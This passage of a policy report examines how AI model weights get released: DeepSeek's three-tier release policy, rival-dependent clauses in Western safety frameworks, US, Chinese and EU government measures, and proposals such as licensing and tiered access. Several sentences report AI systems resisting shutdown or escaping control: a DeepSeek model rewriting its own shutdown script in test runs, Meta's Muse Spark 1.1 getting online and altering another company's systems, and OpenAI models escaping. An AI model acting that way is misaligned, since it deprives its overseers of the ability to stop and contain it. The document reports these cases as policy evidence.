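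Alibaba has a more conventional reason to publish its Qwen models, since its large cloud business earns money when customers rent computers to run them. But it doesn't publish all of them, and in 2025 it kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. On 4 December 2026 it opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has roughly 35 billion weights, about one eighty-fifth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot has no comparable business to support it and gains mainly from adoption of its models. Many foreign customers would hesitate to send confidential data to a company in Beijing, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. American export controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so Moonshot would struggle to supply enough computing power itself. Publishing the weights lets foreign cloud companies provide it.

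The strategy has brought users and investment. Yicai, 刘's newspaper, reported on 30 November that weekly use of Chinese models had reached nine times that of foreign ones. Such counts usually come from services that let programmers choose among many models, and they leave out most of the traffic that goes directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Earlier that month Yicai reported on a DeepSeek funding round of about 100 billion yuan, with 31 backers. The newspaper also warned that Chinese developers had yet to prove they could make money. A company can give models away while its investors expect the users to become profitable eventually, but those investors may one day ask it to stop.

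### When a follower catches up

Suppose the follower in the example catches up with the leader. Customers would now pay for its model, so its earnings from keeping the model closed might rise from 1 to 5. If it would still earn only 3 by publishing, it would keep its model closed, as the leader does. The follower would then stop releasing its models openly just as they became some of the best in the world.

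Taking the lead wouldn't necessarily make an open developer close its models, because openly releasing the best model would win more users than releasing the second best. A company that makes its money from chips or cloud services might earn more by staying open. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed model when Moonshot published it, so Moonshot's behaviour so far doesn't show what it would do in the lead.

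Even if the second company stops releasing its models openly, the third may continue, because it would then have the follower's reasons to publish. The number of capable Chinese developers suggests that some company will usually be in that position. The first AGI would probably be closed, and an open one would follow after a delay, unless AGI costs so much to build that no company behind the leaders can afford to give one away, or someone stops them.

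The leader might also decide not to sell access at all. It can use its own model while selling access to others, so it gains from withholding access only if selling would lose it more than it earns. For example, suppose selling access earns the leader 6, but takes computing power worth 4 to its own research and loses it another 3 by letting rivals distil the model's abilities. The leader would then be better off by 1 if it kept the model to itself. Selling becomes less attractive as models approach AGI, because better open models push down the price the leader can charge, and a model that can do research makes computing power more valuable inside the company.

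So far, when developers have withheld a model, they have mostly done so temporarily, before allowing some wider access. They need revenue to pay for chips, and investors want to see customers. An AGI could weaken this pressure to release if it earned money directly, for example by designing drugs or running businesses that the developer owned. In the race model, everyone is safer when teams don't know their rivals' capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree on anything. Hiding an AGI would also deprive outsiders of the warning that a closed release gives them.

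### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on the gravest risks from its models. The company said it would continue to publish weights, but no longer automatically. It now approves a model separately for its own online service and for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first of this kind written specifically for open weights.

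The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that an overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine a model's tier. A model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at biology can be placed in the top tier.

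| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, mitigation, tests without service safeguards, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red lines |

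Red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek says it will not cross, whatever its rivals do. The categories of red lines come from a framework by the consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

DeepSeek promises to test each model without the filters used in its online service before publishing any weights. In an evaluation DeepSeek commissioned, Concordia AI recently found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the filters and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. For L2 models, DeepSeek also promises to favour protections that still work after release and to consider releasing in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the fullest press account of the document.

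If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve every L2 or L3 release. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), its members come from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The team that tests a model must be independent of the team that releases it, but both work for DeepSeek.

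The policy makes DeepSeek most cautious when it catches up with the leaders, which is also when it has a commercial reason to close its models, according to the two-company example. If DeepSeek withholds a model that has reached L3, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did so because the model was dangerous or because the model had become worth selling. Publishing its analysis of the safety margin would make the reason easier to judge, but DeepSeek hasn't promised to do that, and it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

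### How comparisons with rivals can loosen a rule

A model's tier can change without any change in the model. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot first publishes a model that scores 72, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. Similarly, if a new closed model scores 90, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 moves from L3 to L2.

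These changes make sense if only marginal risk matters, but the comparison can work as a ratchet, because each release raises the baseline against which companies judge the next. Imagine ten open releases, each 5% more capable in a dangerous field than the model before it. Under a rule that considered only the latest step, each would count as a small addition. The tenth would be 63% more capable than the original model (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though nobody would have decided to allow an increase of that size.

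A fixed limit stops small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely. If the red line were 50% above the starting point, the eighth release, at 48% above, could go ahead, but the ninth, at 55%, could not. If DeepSeek also required every model to stay at least 10% below the line, it would have to stop after the sixth release. 程 reports that the company will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which should make a long series of small increases easier to notice.

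The red lines work best when DeepSeek takes the steps itself, because matching or beating the strongest open model puts a release in L2 and triggers the red-line analysis. They would be less effective if a company without such a policy published the ninth model, because DeepSeek could then build a slightly weaker one that was still above the red line but counted as L1. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish it, since the policy rules out any release with unacceptable remaining risk, but the L1 tier would not require the analysis most likely to reveal the problem.

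DeepSeek could also change the lines, since it wrote them. 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Western clauses about rivals

Western laboratories, too, make some of the promises in their safety frameworks depend on what competitors do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several of the versions it lists contain clauses that apply if a rival is less careful.

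| Framework | What a rival must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
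| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Fail to adopt similar measures | Decline to adopt some measures itself | None comparable to the others |
| DeepSeek (December 2026) | Publish a stronger open model | Move its own model to a lower tier | Ordinary safety assessment still applies |

These clauses also rely on the idea of marginal risk, since a company that holds back after a rival's release may lose customers without making anyone much safer. Anthropic moved further in this direction in February 2026, when it revised its policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take together.

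OpenAI and Anthropic at least promised to tell the public if they used their clauses, which would warn governments and customers that the general standard had slipped. DeepSeek's comparison works automatically, so a model can drop a tier without anyone announcing that the standard has changed. But DeepSeek writes the comparison into every release, so the company can't invoke it only when convenient. It also combines the comparison with red lines that don't depend on rivals.

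OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents a direct race to the bottom, but the rival's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. Suppose safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests at one company and 90% at another, and a third company releases a comparable model that blocks only 40%. The first two could both fall to 50% and still be more protective than the third. Customers might then move to whichever of the two refused less, and each could cite the third company to justify weakening its safeguards.

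The clauses could also affect companies other than those that wrote them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, reports that legislation increasingly uses these frameworks as a source and a point of reference. If a legislature copied such a clause into law, the least careful developer could weaken the legal duties of all the others, even from outside that legislature's jurisdiction.

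## What have governments decided so far?

The United States, China and the European Union have been setting terms for the release of AI models since at least 2024. Among them, they have exempted open models from regulation, ordered a company to cut off foreign customers and told exporters to register their models. American developers' freedom to publish model weights is also partly government policy, since federal officials considered restricting it and decided not to.

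### American support for open weights

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back. The NTIA, an agency in that department, asked for written comments in February 2024 and received 332. Its July 2024 report advised against immediate restrictions. The advice was not binding, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

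A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the first American rule on exporting model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if the model had taken more than 10^26 calculations to train. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already download something better. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the rule would have loosened each time somebody published a stronger model.

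The department never enforced the rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind it. They objected to its burden on American companies and its effect on relations with other countries, but not to its exemption for open weights.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". It also calls for federal agencies to support open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. No other government has stated so clearly that developers should choose. But within eleven months officials departed from the plan, which they could do without changing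 any law because it was a policy paper.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. A shared cloud service has no practical way to enforce a nationality rule, so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

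Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government. Anthropic, a closed developer, was making the marginal-risk argument that supporters of open release often use. It also said similar orders could stop every leading developer from launching new models. On 15 June about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, demanded that the government reverse the order, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

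The order also helped a foreign competitor, because restricting American closed models gave customers a reason to prefer an open model that no government could switch off. Z.ai launched its open model GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%.

The order lasted at most 24 days. The 6 July issue of a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported that the Commerce Department had revoked it.

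The department could act without consulting anyone because Congress had exempted export controls from public notice and comment in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A defender of the order could argue that elected legislators had approved such measures in advance, though the Act covered exports in general and passed eight years before the government first used the power against a named AI model.

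Export controls also apply more easily to closed models than to open ones. The regulations generally don't cover software that its makers have published without restrictions. The department could act against a model that Anthropic sold through its own service, but it would have had far less power over one that anyone could download. If a government relies mainly on export law, a developer that fears an order has some reason to publish its model early.

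The government was less formal with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6. Such a request needs no specific legal authority and gives a court little to review. Its force depends on what officials could do to a company that refused, and the Fable order showed that they could take a company's best product off the market.

### The proposed ban on Chinese models

In July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House accused it of building the model by distilling Fable. The Next Web reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University writes in Tech Policy Press that other officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models. He describes the threatened measures as retaliation for the alleged distillation. The government was therefore considering limiting open release largely because of harm to an American company's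 business, although testers had also found that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended networks.

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so officials would have needed another power to keep Chinese weights out. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block dealings with foreign companies during a declared emergency. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on that act to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

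A ban on weights would have been harder to defend in court. Congress excluded "informational materials" from the 1977 act, and federal judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. An American company that distributed Kimi could have argued that weights are informational materials too, much as others argue that they are speech. Congress later passed a separate law on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A durable ban on foreign models might also need legislation.

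The administration didn't go ahead with a ban that summer. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. Nvidia's July letter had urged policymakers not to restrict open models. By mid-August, Chinese open models appeared able to stay on the American market without independent review. Companies that sell or use open models had persuaded the government within weeks. The people most exposed to misuse had no comparable lobby, and no agency asked for their views.

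### A federal review that leaves out open weights

The administration also began reviewing frontier models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, but Conner described the programme as a de facto licensing system. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only", because the government could impose export controls on a company that didn't cooperate. No statute sets out what the reviewers must test, how long they may take or when they may object. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the programme permanent, mandatory and publicly accountable.

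The review apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones. MacCarthy finds this odd and cites Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government could review Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can still withdraw, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta could not recall once its weights were published.

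Reviewing an open model can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards afterwards. A federal reviewer could test a version of any open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge whether that version was safe enough to release. Some people still defend the exclusion by calling such a review pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or get around them by distilling it. His reply understates the difference, since a closed developer can cut off a customer it catches.

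MacCarthy would also ban dangerous models that failed their assessments and require both open and closed models to comply before they could enter the American market. This would turn a private arrangement between officials and a few laboratories into a release rule for everyone who sells there. It would also give the government a power it could use against companies it disliked, as critics fear.

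### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more restrictive approach in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

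The bill is mainly about what companies may build. If developers could not train a system, nobody would have to decide whether to publish it. Its name refers to something more capable than AGI, but an AGI could still fall under the ban if it had enough of the precursor traits. According to Reason's headline, even existing systems would. A vote on this bill would come closer than any of the executive measures to the "democratic greenlight" for building AGI that Lazar and Pascal want.

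Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### Xi Jinping's speech

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In setting out his views on the international development of AI, he also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some observers concluded that Xi had endorsed open weights whatever the risk, but Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

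Xi's phrase about openness also predates the debate. It appeared in China's 2017 national AI plan, before anyone had built a large language model, and at the time referred to open-source software and sharing technology in general. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

The releases the government has allowed are better evidence than the speech. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They had reasons to value these releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenged the high prices of American companies.

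Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end China's support for openness. The most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to communicate through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests would be more likely to end that support. If he is right, China's position depends on how dangerous the models are, and an AGI could change it.

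### China's draft export controls

Three months after the speech, on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published Notice 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The change needs no new legislation because the ministries acted under existing foreign trade law.

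The notice's main text gives no size or computing limits for AI models and refers readers to an annex for the exact scope. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a report for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, lists three alternative thresholds for models: 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten for ability. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV gave the same three, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The business outlet 财新网 also reported the two trillion figure in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

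The main proposals that bear on release are:

| Technology | Export banned | Export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, or meeting any one of the three thresholds |
| Agents, which carry out tasks on their own | High-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Meeting any of several performance levels, such as splitting a task into at least 20 steps with high accuracy |
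| Hacking tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |

A model can exceed the size threshold while falling well short of the computing threshold, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token (a short piece of text). Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of weights used for each token, times the number of tokens. Suppose a model has three trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25, calculations. This is 18% of the computing threshold, but the model is well over the size threshold.

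Existing models with more than two trillion weights include Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. An AGI of any size would presumably also rank in the top ten, unless ten better systems already existed.

### How the Chinese draft treats open release

Meeting a threshold would not stop a company from publishing its weights. The ministry's spokesperson said that companies making AI technology open source would receive automatic licences, which would in effect let them export as soon as they reported it, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They would not cover online access either, so a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a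 website or an app without a licence.

Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export and require a licence, though a company using its own cloud abroad could receive one automatically. The draft therefore burdens a company more for giving its weights privately to one foreign customer than for publishing them. This would make little sense if the only aim were to prevent misuse, because publication reaches far more people.

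The draft makes more sense as a way to keep ownership of technology in China. 荣 connects it to Manus, an AI agent company that began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for more than $2 billion, Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Under the draft, Chinese developers could give their technology away to anyone but would need permission to sell it to a foreign rival.

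The treatment of hacking ability is less clear. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposed ban on malicious-code technology alongside Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits. The controls do not cover the copies of GLM-5.3 that are already public. If officials classified its successor as malicious-code technology and not just a general model, an automatic licence would not allow its export, because Chinese law forbids any export of banned technologies. How officials classify general models could therefore matter more than the thresholds.

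### Registration and the first two clearances

Part of the scheme applied immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a ministry website before exporting any technology in the draft. Exports already under way must also be registered. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or passes into foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the technology, its purpose, destination and expected value. An open release has an unknown number of recipients, so the government can learn from the form when a model is leaving the country but not who will use it.

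On 22 October the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment. The clearance concerned the transfer of the models themselves. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that this was not DeepSeek's first permission to operate abroad, since foreigners had been using its models for years. If the announcement is accurate, China now has a form of government clearance for open release, though it is easy to obtain.

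Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration began. The model has about three trillion weights, well above the reported size threshold, so the draft has not stopped China's largest open release. But registration gives the ministries advance information and an established procedure. A future government could make licences harder to get without creating a new system.

Before publishing the draft, the ministries consulted research institutions, industry bodies and major companies. Two lawyers who took part told the CCTV-affiliated account that the ministries had changed some of the AI controls since an earlier version, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The ministries then accepted public comments until 15 November. The notice sets no date for the final catalogue, and companies must keep registering until it takes effect.

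### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act is the only measure discussed here that an elected legislature has passed. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments did so in May. It covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, including by publishing weights for Europeans to download.

The EU's AI Act treats a model as open source if its licence lets people use, modify and share it and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences restrict use by companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence has such a restriction, so a model can have downloadable weights and still not qualify.

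The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork but not from its copyright duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, and a developer can try to show that a model above it does not pose such a risk.

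| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The three-trillion-weight model in the earlier example would exceed the European computing threshold but not the Chinese one. Training an AGI would almost certainly take well over the European threshold of 10^25 operations unless developers found much more efficient methods. Its developer would therefore have to test it and reduce its risks before publishing the weights, but would not need the Commission's permission. Under a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, developers should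 go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. They largely write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the EU has set rules for making the release decision but left most of the decision to the company.

The Act also regulates unreleased models much less. Its duties for general-purpose models mainly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. A company that used an AGI only for certain internal work could avoid many of them, though people outside the company could still suffer if the system escaped, as OpenAI's models did in July.

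The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would do little about weights people had already downloaded. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing a separate part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but did not propose changing these dates.

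The Commission heard from more than 1,200 people and organisations on its 2020 discussion paper and took further comments on its draft law in 2021. But that draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the governments added them during negotiations, and settled the exemption in its present form in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had pressed for lighter regulation. People who answered the consultations therefore had no chance to comment on that exemption.

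### Who made these decisions?

Executive officials or national leaders were responsible for nine of these eleven measures. Two of the nine, the NTIA report and the AI Action Plan, began with a presidential executive order.

| Measure | Who acted | Public consultation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | US agency | Written comments | Advice against immediate limits |
| Export rule, January 2025 | US Commerce Department | Comments after issue | Abandoned before enforcement |
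| AI Action Plan, 2025 | White House | Written comments | Support for open models |
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | Revoked by 6 July |
| GPT-5.6 request, 2026 | US government | None | Informal pressure on one company |
| Ban on Chinese models, July 2026 | US officials | None, but heavy lobbying | No ban that summer |
| Federal review, 2026 | US government | None | Voluntary; apparently excludes open weights |
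| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Two members of Congress | None yet | Not passed |
| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | None | Support for both openness and control |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Two Chinese ministries | Written comments; companies consulted first | Registration in force, final list pending |
| AI Act, 2024 | European Parliament and governments | Written comments before the exemption existed | In force |

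Five of the eleven involved written comments from the public, but none used public deliberation, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view. Written consultations mostly attract companies, researchers and campaigners who already follow the subject. Officials can learn a great deal from the submissions, but even a large number of them doesn't show what the wider population would choose. Officials are also free to disregard them.

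Elected legislators have had more influence than the single law suggests. Congress created the export powers behind the Fable order, and American voters elected the president whose officials used them. But voters who disliked the order could not have voted anyone out before it ended. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who will write the final catalogue. People in most other countries have no vote on either government's policy.

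Executive decisions have also changed quickly. Within about 18 months, the US government exempted published weights, then left release to developers, then switched off a closed model, and then considered banning foreign open ones. Companies that run closed services can adapt to such changes by withdrawing or restoring access each time. But if the rules allowed open release for even a month, a developer could publish an AGI permanently.

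## How could a society make the decision?

American officials improvised most of their measures in 2026, so developers could not know in advance what would get a model blocked. A standing procedure would settle beforehand who tests a model, how much danger is acceptable and what the developer may do while it waits. A country could choose from six kinds of procedure or combine several of them.

### Six procedures

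A legislature could set a capability threshold by naming a dangerous ability, a test for it and the score above which nobody may publish a model. The developer or a public laboratory would run the test. Companies could plan around such a rule, and courts could check whether officials applied it correctly. But tests go out of date within months, so the legislature would have to keep amending the law or let an agency update the tests. The EU has a similar but simpler threshold of 10^25 calculations used in training, though crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

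A licensing regulator has more discretion. The developer submits its evidence with an application, and the regulator examines the model and grants a licence, refuses one or attaches conditions. Under mandatory testing with a power to block, the developer must submit the model but may publish it after a fixed period unless the agency objects. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays closed under licensing but can be released under the testing system, so a country might require licences for the most capable models and rely on the power to block for the rest.

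Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members meet experts and affected groups over several weekends, then vote on recommendations. How much the vote counts depends on what the government promised beforehand. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. British Columbia had promised a referendum on the voting system its assembly proposed. The assembly's 2004 proposal won nearly 58% of the vote but needed 60%. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "unfiltered", then dropped or weakened many of them.

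An assembly takes months to reach a decision, so it would be too slow to judge each model. It could instead decide every few years how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could apply that limit to each model.

A public developer would own its models, and a board answerable to parliament would decide on their release. In a multinational version, several states would pay for a shared laboratory and vote on its decisions, as European states do at the physics laboratory CERN. Either kind of developer would decide only for its own models, so private companies could still publish theirs unless governments gave the public laboratory a monopoly. A monopoly would concentrate control of AI even more than closed release does.

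Governments could also take a share of existing companies. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. With half the votes, such a fund could strongly influence release decisions. But if its main job were to pay dividends, it would have the same financial interest in release as the other shareholders.

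Under "regulated source", a public body sets standards for handling a model, and every organisation that meets them gets the weights and code. The body could also require developers to share with one another, so each would gain less from racing ahead. Critics object that this is more centralised than closed release, because even the developer would need permission. Supporters answer that more organisations would have the model than if one company kept it.

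Each extra holder is also another place the weights could leak from. If each holder has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten holders and 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99^50).

### Release in tiers

Tiered release sorts models by danger and sets different terms of access for each class. *Beyond the Binary* would have national AI safety institutes set the thresholds and publish their test methods. Specialists would help with particular dangers, as scientists already advise the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The developer could present a safety case made up of precise claims about the model's safety, evidence for each claim and an argument connecting the two.

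A model below the thresholds could be open to everyone. If a model above them would be valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it after a check, much as medical researchers apply for data from UK Biobank. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they use the model without obtaining its weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer would not release the model. A model could move to a more open tier as safeguards and methods of tracing copies improved.

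*Beyond the Binary* gives no numerical thresholds. Its plan to let vetted researchers download model weights also depends on every researcher keeping them secure. Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA 1 weights in February 2023, and they leaked online about a week later.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose rules about who may use a model as well as what its developer may publish. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models with open weights. Tier 2, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use these models, the provider logs how they use them, and nobody may publish the weights.

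Four measures determine the tier:

- Capability, judged from training computation, benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities.
- Autonomy, on a scale from 0, where the system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources or create further agents.
- The field of use, since a mistake in aviation or biological design can do more harm than one in most other fields.
- The declared purpose and the safety record.

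A model's highest score determines its tier. A model that scores 2 for capability, 1 for its field, 2 for purpose and 3 for autonomy goes into Tier 3. A company therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

Toh and Jain want an independent evaluation body to assign the tiers and a standards organisation to coordinate between countries. If a developer has not shown that its model is safe, or testers can remove its safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows or would move up a tier until there is better evidence. This rule would affect a great many models, since the safeguards on open weights are easy to remove.

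An AGI would almost certainly belong in Tier 3, so MAIAM settles in advance whether it can be published. MAIAM would also end the current practice of selling the best closed models to anyone who can pay. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers would limit the damage.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open models, describes releasing a model in stages. A small group first uses the model through an API. Access then widens to the public, with monitoring. Customers may also fine-tune the model on the company's computers, while vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. Finally, the company may publish the weights. At each stage, the company chooses "the most open option the evidence supports", considering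 both the model and whether defenders are ready for it.

Thinking Machines has applied part of this approach to its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested both for a wide range of harms, and four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Staff also trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that these gave no new help with weapons or hacking. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

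Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify a move from one stage to the next, or what should prevent one. The company also judges its own models, and it sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as an intermediate stage. A regulator could adopt the same stages and judge the models itself.

| Proposal | What testers measure | Who judges | What widens access | What narrows access |
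|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Dangerous abilities in specific scenarios; strength of safeguards | Safety institutes set the thresholds | Better safeguards and tracing | Crossing a danger threshold |
| MAIAM | Capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety record | Independent evaluation body | Missing safety evidence arrives | A higher result on any measure, or removable safeguards |
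| Thinking Machines | Harmful abilities with and without safeguards; readiness of defenders | The company | Good results at the current stage | Not yet defined |

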